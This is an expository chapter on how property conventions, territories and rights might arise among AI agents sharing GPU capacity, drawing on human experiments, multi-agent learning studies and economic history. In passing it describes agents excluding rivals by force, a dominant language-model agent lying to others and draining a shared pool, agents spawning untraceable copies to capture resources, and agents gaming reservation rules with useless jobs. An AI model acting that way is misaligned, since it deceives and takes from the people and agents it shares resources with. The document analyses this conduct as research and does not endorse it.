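Fabbri and colleagues tested which marks of a holder people use. Their 474 participants, mostly students at a university in Rome, played 30 rounds in groups of six, each round with a partner chosen at random from the group. One player in each pair first received a distinguishing mark. Both then chose whether to insist on 50 tokens or give way. If both insisted, each lost 25. If only one insisted, that player got all 50, and if both gave way, each got 15. The instructions called the choices A and B and never mentioned property or possession.

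If players ignored the marks, they would be in equilibrium when each insisted with probability 7/12, earning an average of 6.25 tokens a round. (The article gives 7.5, which does not follow from its payoffs.) If they followed any convention based on the marks and each had the favoured role half the time, they would average 25.

Five groups of participants received different kinds of mark. In the table, "holder" means the player with the tokens or, if nobody had them yet, the player with the favoured colour.

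| Version | How one player stood out | Holders who insisted | Other players who insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Did best at a one-minute task of moving sliders, and got the tokens | 73% | 32% |
| Treasure Trove | Found the tokens first behind one of 25 squares | 67% | 42% |
| Master Red | Won the same treasure hunt, but got only a colour label | 61% | 31% |
| Gift | Got the tokens at random | 57% | 36% |
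| Lucky Red | Got a colour label at random | 54% | 52% |

These rates are approximate conversions of Fabbri and colleagues' regression coefficients for a typical participant. Some of the differences are too small to be reliable. Holders insisted significantly more often in Labour than in Gift, Master Red or Lucky Red, but the gap between Labour and Treasure Trove was uncertain. Among the other players, only those in Lucky Red clearly insisted more often than those in Labour after adjustment for personal characteristics.

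The random colour failed as a signal, although in theory it would have worked as well as possession. Both kinds of player insisted about half the time, and only one of the 15 Lucky Red groups settled into a clear pattern. A scheduler's rule such as "the lower job number goes first" might fail in the same way if nobody told the agents to follow it.

Possession helped pairs follow the bourgeois pattern, and groups did not settle on the opposite rule when one player held the tokens. But earning the role seems to have mattered at least as much. In Master Red, nobody held the tokens before the contest, yet pairs followed the bourgeois pattern about as often as in Labour and significantly more often than in Gift, where one player held the tokens by luck.

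The holder in this game had no practical reason to value the tokens more, so settlement costs cannot explain the result. Upbringing might, because the participants had lived with property law all their lives. Fabbri and colleagues accept that this could have influenced them, though they cite research suggesting that young children already respect possession. The experiment shows which signals people pick up without instruction, but software with no such background might not pick up the same ones.

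### Language models' judgments about ownership

*Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (Boyer, 2022) traces people's intuitions about ownership to two mental systems, one for competing over resources and one for cooperating. Language models did not evolve these systems, but they may have absorbed the intuitions from the human writing they learn from.

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 short disputes to 108 people recruited in China and to 24 configurations of language models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. Each model judged every dispute five times.

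On average, a model's answers overlapped with a person's by about 70 per cent, the same as between two people. Two models' answers overlapped by 83 per cent. Models also split ownership more evenly than people did, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.51 on a scale from 0, where one claimant gets everything, to 1, where all get the same. People formed distinct camps in 14 of the disputes, and in 11 of those the models converged on a single view.

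In one dispute about first possession, a person digs a piece of amber out of the sand, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and someone else finds it nearby. People typically gave all 100 points to the second finder. Models split into two groups, one giving the second finder 40 points and the other 70.

Other disputes were between the maker of an object and the owner of its material. For a rabbit woven from someone else's grass, both people and models strongly favoured the maker. When the material was gold instead of grass, people cut the maker's share by 43 points and models by 21.

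People and models disagreed more about prior use. In one case, someone moves into a remote cottage that seems abandoned and repairs it for years, until the neighbours see him as the owner. The cottage's heir still has the papers. People typically gave the heir 89 points, while models gave 45. Across related disputes, models gave a later holder 16 points more when others recognised that person as the owner, whereas people gave about 4 points fewer. The disputes differed in other ways too, so neither the material nor the recognition can be singled out as the cause.

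Agreement among models could help agents coordinate, but roughly even splits would not, because only one job can run in a GPU slot. An agent that assigns 55 per cent of the slot to the studio and 45 per cent to the bank still has to decide whose job runs. The amber dispute is worse, because the claimants' agents would both insist on their claims if each belonged to the camp that favoured its own side.

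These are also judgments about other people's belongings, and they had no consequences. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a model acts on its answers. An agent might assign the studio 80 points and still take the slot because its principal rewards finishing on time. Another might give up the slot only because the provider suspends agents that fight. Fabbri and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring conduct, since the participants' choices affected their own earnings.

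### Copies, forks and shutdowns

All of these tests depend on knowing who each claimant is. This can be unclear when an agent forks, meaning that a copy starts with the same memories and then acts independently. If the studio's agent forks while it holds the slot, both versions remember reserving it and doing the work. Their past therefore can't settle which has the better claim by first possession or labour, although only one of them may control the running job.

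The problem largely disappears if the studio holds the claim and its agents only use it. The studio can then decide which copy gets the slot, and it keeps the slot if it shuts a copy down. If an agent held the claim, shutting it down might leave the remaining time unowned. Even when the studio holds the claim, the provider has to make sure that two copies don't use the same reservation at once.

The harder case is an agent with no obvious principal. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in 2023 that if one agent creates another without being told to, nobody owns the new agent. Fagan disagrees. In his example, a company called Parent builds Orphan AI to look for gaps between existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without telling Parent, Orphan AI uses some of its discoveries to set up a separate business. Fagan assumes for the sake of argument that the law would allow this, and would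 give the business to Parent by accession. He argues that Parent would invest less in building such systems if it could not count on the profits, so he also rejects splitting the profits.

### Lost and abandoned agents

Accession works only if someone can trace the agent to its source. An owner may lose track of an agent by accident, or hide the connection to avoid tax or liability. If an untraceable agent runs on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it runs on a public cloud, he would give it to the first party that gains decrypted access to it, rather than to the cloud company, which has no special reason to put it to good use. A quick transfer gives the new owner a reason to improve the agent and makes them responsible for its taxes. For agents that cost more to capture than they are worth, governments or charities could offer bounties.

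Fagan compares untraceable agents to lost property. A loose banknote on a restaurant floor normally goes to the finder, but the restaurant looks after a forgotten wallet, because the owner may remember where she left it. The owner of an untraceable agent cannot come back for it, so Fagan treats the agent as lost. He also notes that an escaped wild animal remains its captor's property only if the captor recovers it soon.

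A GPU provider could apply the same idea when a network fault kills a job and leaves its slot empty. The studio's agent would have a grace period of a few minutes to return, after which other agents could claim the slot. Without such a limit, an agent that had crashed for good could block the chip for the whole hour.

Fagan argues that giving lost agents to finders does not discourage people from building them, because owners do not expect to lose them. In his own example, an agent that costs 91 to build and is worth 100 is a good investment if its owner ignores the risk of loss. A 10 per cent chance of losing it lowers its expected value to 90, and nobody builds it. But a firm with thousands of agents would probably expect to lose a few. The rule also rewards breaking into other people's cloud accounts, although Fagan acknowledges that current law and contracts prohibit this. A thief could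 delete the records that connect an agent to its owner and then claim to have found it.

### Why equal shares invite copying

Copying also undermines equal division, which looks fairer than first possession. Suppose a provider divides 12 GPU hours a day equally among the agents that ask. If the bank and the studio each run one agent, each gets six hours. If the studio starts a second copy of its agent, it gets eight hours and the bank gets four, although the studio has no more work than before. The bank can regain its share by copying its own agent.

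If running each agent costs as much as half a GPU hour, this continues until both firms have six agents, when neither can gain by adding or removing one. Each firm still gets six hours, but it now spends the equivalent of three hours on running its agents, up from half an hour at the start. The waste grows with the number of competitors. When copies are cheap, k identical principals together spend about (k − 1)/k of the total value on them, so ten would waste about nine-tenths.

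First-come rules have a milder form of the same problem. A principal with a hundred agents has more chances of being first to an empty slot, but once an agent holds the slot, extra agents add nothing to its claim.

Equal shares per principal would remove the incentive, since the bank and the studio would each get six hours however many agents they ran. But a principal could open accounts under other names. Fagan points out that an AI system could do something similar by creating untraceable agents that pass their earnings back to it. To divide the hours fairly, the provider would need to know which agents work for the same principal.

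## Territory: how learning agents come to exclude others from a shared resource

The bank and the studio could each give their agent certain chips to use and guard, instead of dividing GPU hours one at a time. Those chips would be that agent's territory, an area whose occupant keeps others out. Agents with territories only have to settle the borders, not who gets each item inside them. Someone still has to spend effort keeping intruders out.

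### When a territory is worth defending

A territory is worth defending if the benefits of having a resource to oneself outweigh the drawbacks of keeping others out. This condition is called economic defendability. Smith and Hanowell (2021), in *Resource Defense*, trace the idea to a short 1964 paper by the biologist Jerram Brown, who tried to explain why some bird species hold territories, others don't, and some switch between the two.

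Suppose the bank's agent can use at most 10 GPU hours a day from a pool, and an intruder takes half the pool unless it is kept out. The agent loses the equivalent of 2 hours by keeping it out. If the pool has 10 hours, defending it leaves the agent with 8 and sharing it leaves 5. If the pool has only 3, defending leaves 1 and sharing leaves 1.5. If it has 18, the agent can't use them all, so defending leaves 8 and sharing leaves 9. Defending leaves the agent with more than sharing only when the pool has between 4 and 16 hours. If more intruders raise the loss from defending to 4 hours, the range shrinks to between 8 and 12.

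Predictability also affects whether a pool is worth defending. A pool that offers nothing one day and 20 hours the next still averages 10 hours a day, but an agent gains nothing by defending it on either day, because there is nothing to defend on the first and enough for both agents on the second.

Biologists expect the same pattern in animals. According to *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, defence should usually peak when food is moderately abundant and moderately clumped, and it takes more effort when intrusions are frequent. *Pathways to social inequality* adds that dense resources require less effort to defend because they occupy less space, and predictable ones because they are easier to find and watch.

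The evidence from human foragers is less consistent. *Territoriality Among Human Foragers* (Cashdan, 1983) compared four Bushman groups and found that the most territorial lived where resources were sparsest and most variable. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* tested the theory on a large ethnographic database and found that its prediction about dense, predictable resources on land did worse than a rival model's. Density and predictability are therefore only rough guides to whether a resource is worth defending. They may be even rougher for AI agents, because a login can keep others out of a GPU pool with very little effort, however much capacity the pool has.

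### The apple-harvesting experiment

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a simple video game in which agents collect apples. The agents used reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that brought them more reward. Each agent learned separately and only from its own reward. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards.

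Apples grow back faster where more of them remain. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing its apple if more than four apples are left within two squares, 5 per cent if three or four are left, and 1 per cent if one or two are left. If none are left, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent can also fire a "time-out beam", which takes any agent it hits out of the game for 25 steps. A hit does not directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses the chance to harvest and the shooter loses the time it spent aiming.

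An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without running out of apples. Groups went through three phases. For about 900 games, the agents harvested clumsily, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about the 1,500th game, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

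The recovery came because agents learned to shoot rivals, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful, so fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam the agents shot with, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the game.

To find out whether an agent would claim a territory, Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. The armed agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and shoot agents that came in. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. It also collected more apples than they did. This fits the economic argument that an owner has a reason to conserve a resource because no one else will get the future harvest.

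The experiment shows exclusion but not mutual respect, because only one agent had the beam. Under the bourgeois convention, a newcomer gives way even though it could fight, whereas here newcomers could not fight, and the beam removed any that stayed in the territory. The armed agent never had to respect another agent's territory. One test for respect would be to disable the beam after training and see whether the other agents still stayed out.

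In groups where every agent could shoot, Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent earned more by shooting no matter how many others did, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. The group as a whole would have earned the most if seven agents had not shot.

In another set of runs, Perolat and colleagues had twelve armed agents learn on maps with four apple-growing regions. They measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Equality was lower when walls enclosed each region and left a single entrance than when there were extra entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region had denser apples, which regrew faster.

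Economic defendability would predict both results, since a single entrance makes the territory easy to defend and dense apples make it worth defending. But the advantage went to the agent that learned first. This differs from first possession, because an agent that arrived early but couldn't guard the entrance had no claim that the others recognised.

Researchers still use the apple game. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes agents that learn in it as typically going through the same three phases.

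### Territories among agents with equal powers

DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games, includes several called Territory in which all players have the same powers. Players claim walls by painting them in their own colour. Once the paint on a wall has dried for 25 steps, its owner receives a reward from it at random intervals. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits permanently destroy a wall or eliminate a player, whose walls then become unclaimed.

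In the version called Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms, so they can divide the map peacefully by staying where they are. A player that breaks into a neighbour's room may gain a lot, but it leaves its own room undefended, which gives other players a reason to invade. The fighting can then spread, and destroyed walls are lost permanently. In another version, five players start outside a maze that changes from game to game, so they have to find new borders each time.

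*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the tests. Developers can train their agents on a map, but then test them with unfamiliar players and allow no further learning. In one test of Territory: Rooms, an aggressive stranger joins eight agents that trained together. In another, the stranger does nothing, and the eight are tempted by a room that nobody defends. These tests resemble a cloud platform more than the apple game does, because agents from different firms will often meet there without having trained together.

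A high score doesn't show that an agent respects territories. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which analyses entries to a Melting Pot contest, explains that the score is the average reward of the tested agents, scaled so that anything above 1 beats the best baseline. In one Territory test, all the other players do nothing, and the tested agent does best by claiming as much of the map as possible. An agent could therefore do well by leaving strong neighbours alone and taking everything from passive ones. Such an agent might see people who rarely check their accounts as passive neighbours.

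Respect for others' territory can also succeed where individuals are free to fight. Morris and MacEachern (2013), in *Respect for property rights*, simulated animals choosing between two habitats. "Despotic" individuals challenged others for the best territories and defended their own. "Pre-emptive" individuals settled only in empty space and gave it up when challenged. The two types often coexisted, but the pre-emptive type did better overall, especially when defence was costly. This presumably depends on displaced individuals having somewhere else to go, because otherwise the desperado effect could set in.

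### Dividing a resource by a shared signal

Designers can also program agents to respect territories. In *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (2026), agents wander around a network until each has a node to itself. An agent that is alone on an unowned node becomes its owner, and any agent that arrives later has to leave at the next step. The rule preserves progress toward giving each agent its own node, but it doesn't explain why an agent would choose to respect owners, because the agents can't disobey.

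Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, study agents that learn to divide radio channels among themselves without anyone assigning roles. The agents are wireless devices, and if two transmit on the same channel at once, both messages fail and both devices waste power. All the devices can see a changing number unrelated to radio, such as the decimals of a stock price. They reach a correlated equilibrium by learning to respond to this number differently.

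Each device keeps a table that lists, for each possible number, which channel to use or whether to stay silent. The channels in the table are random at first. After a successful transmission, a device keeps its choice for that number. After a collision, each device involved gives up its choice with a fixed probability. A silent device checks a random channel and claims it for that number if it is free. Once a device has a channel to itself for a given number, the others leave that channel alone, so the procedure amounts to respecting the holder separately for each number.

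With only one number, the same devices would hold the channels forever. With more numbers, chance spreads access more evenly. For N devices, C channels and K numbers, Cigler and Faltings derive a fairness score of

J = CK / (CK + N − C),

where 1 means that all devices get the same access. Ten devices sharing one channel score 0.1 with a single number, 0.5 with nine numbers and 0.9 with 81. In simulations, the time the devices needed to settle grew roughly in proportion to K.

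Newcomers can upset this balance. Cigler and Faltings started some simulations with a quarter of the devices and added the others one by one. When newcomers on a single channel began by transmitting at every number, the last quarter to arrive ended up with about 4.5 times as much access as the first. When newcomers began by claiming only a modest share, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. A provider that relied on such a scheme would have to decide how large a share new agents may claim at the start.

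The procedure also assumes that the devices cooperate. If devices lose nothing by transmitting, a selfish one can transmit all the time until the others' best option is to stop trying. This is called a "bully" strategy. Unlike the armed agent in the apple game, a bully needs no special power. Cigler and Faltings suggest that using the resource should require a device to give something up, such as the energy a transmission takes or a payment.

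### Language-model agents with unequal rights

Language models start with some knowledge of fishing quotas and overgrazing, but this knowledge has not been enough to protect shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a simulation in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. All GovSim agents have the same rights, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when one agent may take more than the others.

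Four copies of the same model share a pool that starts at 120 units. In each of 12 rounds, they decide how much to take. Whatever is left then doubles, up to 120, but the pool collapses if less than 12 is left. An agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

In the equal version, each agent may take up to 30 units. In the boss version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, one agent also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is and may lie. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

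| Model | Equal rights | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borah tested five more models. Across all eleven, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal rights, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Borah's score for equality of earnings also fell, by 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 per cent respectively. The pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share.

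These kings depleted the pool, whereas the armed agent in the apple game conserved its territory. One difference is that a king may take everything but has no right to exclude the others. If it leaves something in the pool, the others get to take from it first in the next round, so it has less reason to save.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because many kings also lower their own earnings. If all four agents take 15 units from a full pool, the pool refills and the king earns 20 per round, or 240 over the game. If the king instead takes all 75 units that the others leave in the first round, it earns 25 and the game is effectively over. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of the remainder on average, and the pool collapsed almost at once. It did this even though it correctly answered all 50 questions in a separate test of how much an agent could sustainably take.

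Borah's agents could not talk, punish one another or form coalitions, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old when Borah tested them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five language-model agents that share a fishery pass laws to penalise large catches, move resources between members or expel a member. In the harshest setting, fishing alone cannot support all five.

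Expulsion could relieve pressure on the fish, much as the time-out beam did for the apples, but here the agents have to vote for it. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, and then voted those laws down. Their willingness to sacrifice others or themselves depended on how scarce the fish were and on a single sentence in the task's framing. They could also be much less willing to expel anyone when they started with resources.

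## When property rights are worth creating: Demsetz's theory and the frontier evidence

The agents in the fishery simulation voted down the laws that would have saved the group. Human communities have created rights to protect some shared resources and left others open to everyone. The economist Harold Demsetz proposed an explanation for this difference in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967).

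His explanation starts from externalities, which are effects on other people that a decision-maker has no reason to consider. If anyone may hunt anywhere, a hunter who kills a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else but bears little of that loss. Demsetz adds that such an effect remains an externality only while making the hunter take it into account would be more trouble than it is worth. A change in rights can "internalize" the effect. If the hunter has the land to himself, a beaver he spares today is one he can catch next year.

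Demsetz argues that property rights develop "when the gains of internalization become larger than the cost of internalization". The costs include agreeing on the rights, marking boundaries and keeping intruders out. New technology or new markets can change either the gains or the costs. Demsetz did not assume that people make this calculation consciously. Customs and court rulings may change by trial and error, and the ones that work tend to last.

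Suppose customers pay a flat fee for a shared GPU pool, and their agents can run optional extra tests on it. Each test is worth $4 to the customer whose agent runs it, but it causes delays that cost other customers $10. The agent runs it anyway, and the customers as a group lose $6 per test, or $600 a day if there are 100 tests. The provider could instead give each customer a metered share of the pool, so that an extra test would delay only that customer's own jobs. Nobody would then run a test worth $4 at a cost of $10. But if metering and policing the shares costs $800 a day, the customers are better off with the open pool.

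A price rise could make shares worthwhile. If GPU time doubles in value, each test is worth 8 and the delay costs 20, so the open pool wastes 1,200 a day, which is more than the 800 that shares cost. Shares would also be worthwhile at the old prices if a cheaper meter cut their cost to 500 a day.

The customers could also pay one another to run fewer tests, but Demsetz explains why such deals are difficult when a resource is open to all. In his example, a farmer wants to pay an engineer not to dam a stream on common land. The engineer can promise not to build the dam but can't promise that nobody else will. If the engineer owned the site, the farmer would need only one agreement. The problem is worse in the GPU pool, because a customer who is paid to stop one agent can start another.

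### Beavers, bison and barbed wire

Demsetz's main example comes from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's work on the Montagnais, an Indigenous people around Quebec. Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in missionaries' accounts from 1633–34 and 1647–48. At that time people hunted mainly for food and needed few furs, so one family's hunting did little harm to another's. The European fur trade then made pelts more valuable, and people hunted more.

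By the early eighteenth century, groups around Quebec were dividing up hunting grounds, at first only temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to show which ground was theirs. By the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable, and they were oldest and most developed near the early centres of the fur trade. Another anthropologist, Frank Speck, reported that families on the Labrador Peninsula hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept a tract in the middle as a reserve.

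Demsetz contrasts this with the southwestern plains, where similar rights did not develop. The plains had no animals as commercially valuable as beaver until Europeans brought cattle, and the grazing animals there wandered over long distances. Forest animals stay in a small area, so a family that spares them has a better chance of benefiting later.

The American bison shows that scarcity alone does not produce property rights. Hunters reduced the herds from at least 10 million animals to fewer than 1,000 in the 1870s and 1880s. According to Parker's *Questions of Property Rights*, the price of bison hides did not rise as the animals disappeared, because buyers could use cattle hides instead. Nobody therefore had enough reason to fence and domesticate bison. This is consistent with Demsetz's thesis, but the thesis is hard to refute, because wherever rights fail to appear, a defender can say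 that they must have cost too much. Cases in which the cost visibly changed are better tests.

Farmers on the American frontier already had legal protection against roaming cattle, but they could not enforce it without fences. Barbed wire, invented in the 1870s, made enforcement much cheaper, as a cheaper meter would in the GPU pool. Parker discusses it in connection with a 1975 study by Terry Anderson and Peter Hill, who traced the development of rights to land, livestock and water on the frontier. Population and farm productivity on the Great Plains then grew rapidly, for which Parker cites a 2010 study by Richard Hornbeck.

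### Why hunters still depleted the beaver

The hunting territories did not solve overhunting as neatly as Demsetz suggests. He himself quotes an exception to the rules, which allowed a starving hunter to kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. McManus (1972) examined this exception in *An Economic Analysis of Indian Behavior in the North American Fur Trade*, a study he said had "barely begun". *The Evolution of Property Rights* (Krier, 2008) summarises the argument that the exception insured people against starvation but also contributed to a sharp fall in beaver numbers. A family had less reason to spare a beaver if someone else might eat it.

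*Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993) compares the areas around three trading posts of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm that bought furs from Indigenous hunters. French traders competed with the company near Fort Albany and York Factory. The company responded by paying more, and hunters took more beaver than the population could sustain. Around Churchill, where there were no French rivals, beaver numbers declined but the study found no overharvesting. The company was the only buyer there, and it passed on little of the rise in European prices to hunters, according to *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999).

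In Britain, the price of a beaver pelt rose from about 5 shillings between 1713 and 1722 to more than 12 between 1746 and 1763. Nobody counted beavers at the time, but in simulations by Carlos and Lewis, stocks stayed near the level that allows the largest sustainable harvest until the 1730s and then fell to about half that level. Fort Albany received roughly 19,000 skins a year early in the century and 3,600 in 1770.

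Carlos and Lewis attribute the depletion to high prices combined with the exception for hungry hunters and related customs of generosity. If hunters near Churchill had similar customs, the exception alone cannot have been enough to cause depletion. These posts were across the bay from the Labrador Peninsula, so their records do not disprove Leacock's account of the territories. They do reveal a risk that Demsetz's thesis omits. A higher price makes rights more worthwhile, but it also encourages people to take more where rights are weak.

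The hunting territories may not have been private property. For *Common Property Resources and Hunting Territories*, Berkes (1986) interviewed Cree hunters at Chisasibi, on James Bay. A "beaver boss" there decides who may trap in an area, how many beaver they may take and when the season ends. But he cannot sell the land, and he is not allowed to stop people from taking what their families need to survive. Berkes calls such bosses stewards of common property and concludes that Demsetz chose the wrong example. Interviews from the 1980s cannot establish how the Montagnais held land in 1750, but they show that a marked territory with someone in charge need not be private.

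Even so, Berkes's evidence supports part of Demsetz's reasoning. The Chisasibi hunters also had "goose bosses", a system they had almost abandoned by 1975 but revived a few years later, when uncontrolled hunting had left everyone with fewer geese. There were no goose territories at Waskaganish, where all hunters could easily reach the bay and nobody could have kept the others out. Scarcity led the Chisasibi hunters to tighten their rules, but they did so by managing the hunt together. Users of a GPU pool might likewise prefer a stricter queue to individual shares.

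### Who creates the rights, and who loses

Krier mainly objects that Demsetz does not explain who weighs the gains against the costs and then puts the new rights in place. Hunters overuse a common resource because they cannot agree to hunt less, yet they would have to agree on a whole system of rights to solve the problem. Krier makes similar criticisms of Anderson and Hill's frontier study.

Conventions might fill the gap, because people can get into the habit of respecting holders without a meeting or vote. But Krier points out that, on this account, a rise in value can threaten property rights. In the hawk–dove game from earlier, a newcomer gives way because fighting for an hour worth 60 would earn it −20 on average. If the hour becomes worth 120 and the loser of a fight still loses 100, fighting earns 10 on average, and newcomers no longer have a reason to give way. A rise in value can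 therefore weaken informal respect for holders while making formal rights more useful.

Sometimes the people who supply protection are also part of the threat. Parker describes militias in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that tax miners in return for crude protection, partly from the militias' own violence. Rights can also develop slowly even when a government could create them. In *Reconsidering the Evolution of Private Property*, Wyman examines why tradable fishing quotas were slow to develop in US federal waters after 1976, and finds a large gap between theories of property and how it actually evolves.

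Demsetz's thesis also does not settle who gets the rights. In his example of slavery, the law could give people a right to their own freedom, so that employers had to pay for their labour. It could instead give slaveholders title to them, so that the slaveholders had to consider what the slaves would pay to be free. Demsetz argues that both rules internalize the cost of labour if the parties can trade the rights, but that they distribute wealth differently. A system of rights can therefore pass his test and still be terrible for the people it leaves with nothing.

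### Claims in the California Gold Rush

Prospectors who rushed to California after gold was discovered in January 1848 found no working system of mining law. Most of the gold was on federal land, where miners were legally trespassers, but the government did not evict them. *The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) uses this case to test how property rights emerge without a state.

In 1848, nearly 10,000 people went to mine California's gold fields, which soon covered more than 10,000 square miles. Umbeck found no agreement from that year giving an individual exclusive rights to a plot. By the end of 1849, California had about 107,000 people, and miners were measuring out claims with tape. As Demsetz would expect, rights to land appeared when land became scarce.

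Umbeck adds that when a resource becomes more valuable, stealing it becomes more profitable, so protecting it also costs more. In the GPU example, suppose that shares cost 500 a day plus half of the waste they prevent. They cost 800 when they save 600, and 1,100 when they save 1,200. The price rise still makes shares worth creating, but only by 100 a day. If the cost of protection rose as fast as the gains, no price rise would be enough. Umbeck has to assume that the cost rises more slowly.

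Miners' rules for sharing gold depended partly on what they could monitor. Small teams washed gravel in a cradle, a wooden box they rocked to separate out the gold. They emptied it together and divided the gold equally. But whoever found a nugget heavier than half an ounce before it reached the cradle could keep it. Umbeck thinks they allowed this because nuggets were easy to hide, and enforcing equal shares would have meant watching one another all day.

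Miners set each district's rules at meetings. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of their agreements, and they had decided every one by majority vote. He suggests that if miners were about equally able to shoot one another, the majority would have won a fight anyway. On one river bar, newcomers outnumbered the claim holders and voted to cut claims to forty feet. The holders had to accept the smaller claims, and many of the newcomers still got nothing. AI agents could not safely copy this procedure, because a principal could win the vote by starting more agents.

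In *Gold Rush Legacy*, Clay and Wright (2012) dispute that these rules made claims secure. They examined 52 district codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, and 42 required the holder to work it. If the holder stopped without a good excuse, someone else could take over the claim. Miners called this claim-jumping. It was usually legitimate under the codes and was the most common way to get a claim.

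Clay and Wright explain these rules by the way miners searched for gold. Few deposits were rich, and most miners worked a plot only until they knew whether it held one. They therefore cared about access to the next plot as well as keeping the current one. Some people lost out under the rules, and eight of the codes restricted foreign miners.

Umbeck notes that miners invested heavily in ditches and sluices and paid thousands of dollars for some claims, which they would hardly have done without some confidence in keeping them. Clay and Wright describe chronic insecurity and litigation in *Order Without Law*. Both can be true, because a claim could be worth buying even if its owner had to keep working it and might have to defend it in court. A similar work requirement for GPU reservations would cancel them when the chip sits idle. A provider can check whether a chip is idle more easily than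 miners could check whether an absent neighbour was ill, but an agent could run useless jobs to keep its reservation.

### How a race to claim first can use up the gains

Some of the first mining parties let members keep whatever they dug up but did not assign them plots. When one man found a rich spot, the others hurried to dig beside him. Umbeck reports that four or five men often worked within a circle six feet across, and that miners spied on one another and tried to keep discoveries secret. This effort used up much of the gold's value.

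Exclusive claims keep others out once a resource is claimed, but they can also start a race to claim it first. Suppose a provider gives a block of GPU time worth 1,000 to the first agent that asks for it. To have a chance, an agent must spend 100 on watching for the offer and on a fast connection, and all agents that do so are equally likely to win. With four agents in the race, each wins 250 on average, so others still gain by joining. Once there are ten, each spends 100 to win an average of 100, and together they spend the block's whole value.

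Stronger rights do not solve this problem. If better protection makes the block worth 2,000, twenty agents join the race and together spend 2,000. The waste is smaller if one agent is so much faster that the others don't compete, but then the same agent wins every time. The same risk arises when governments assign radio spectrum to whoever applies first.

A race can also produce something useful. Clay and Wright acknowledge that the Gold Rush involved some waste, but they emphasise the discoveries that came from the search. Gold prospectors came across the Comstock silver deposits in Nevada, and a later search for silver in Montana led to what became the country's largest copper mine. But agents racing for a GPU slot that everyone knows will open at two o'clock discover nothing, so almost all their effort to be first is wasted.

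### Which resources agents would divide first

The evidence for Demsetz's thesis comes from hunters, farmers and miners, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. If it carries over, rights should appear first for resources that are valuable, easy to meter and easy to keep others out of. GPU hours and API quotas fit, since providers can already measure use by account and block requests. Rights to a shared message channel would probably come later, because one extra message does little harm and it is hard to work out which agent's message delayed which job. Rights to data should be harder still to establish, because a copy can escape any boundary.

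A platform's provider can also overcome the difficulty Krier identifies, because it controls the machines and can impose shares without the agents' agreement. It will do so when it expects to gain, which may not be when its customers would gain. No single provider has that power over a resource used by agents from many platforms, so rights to it may develop later, even if they would bring greater gains. Until then, a rise in the resource's value may mainly encourage agents to take more of it, as it did around Fort Albany.

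## Producing or taking: what agents do when holdings are insecure

When a resource becomes more valuable, an agent can work to earn more of it or take it from others, which economists call appropriation. In the hawk–dove game, the agents fought over a prize of fixed size. But when holdings are insecure, fighting shrinks the prize, because an agent produces nothing during the time it spends taking or guarding things.

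Suppose the bank and the studio each give their agent 100 spare GPU hours to earn money by transcribing recordings for an outside customer. One hour of transcribing produces one unit of finished work. The files go into a shared folder, and the customer pays the agent whose name is on each file. Either agent can put its name on the other's files, so each can also spend hours claiming the other's files and changing the names back on its own.

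### How much effort goes into fighting

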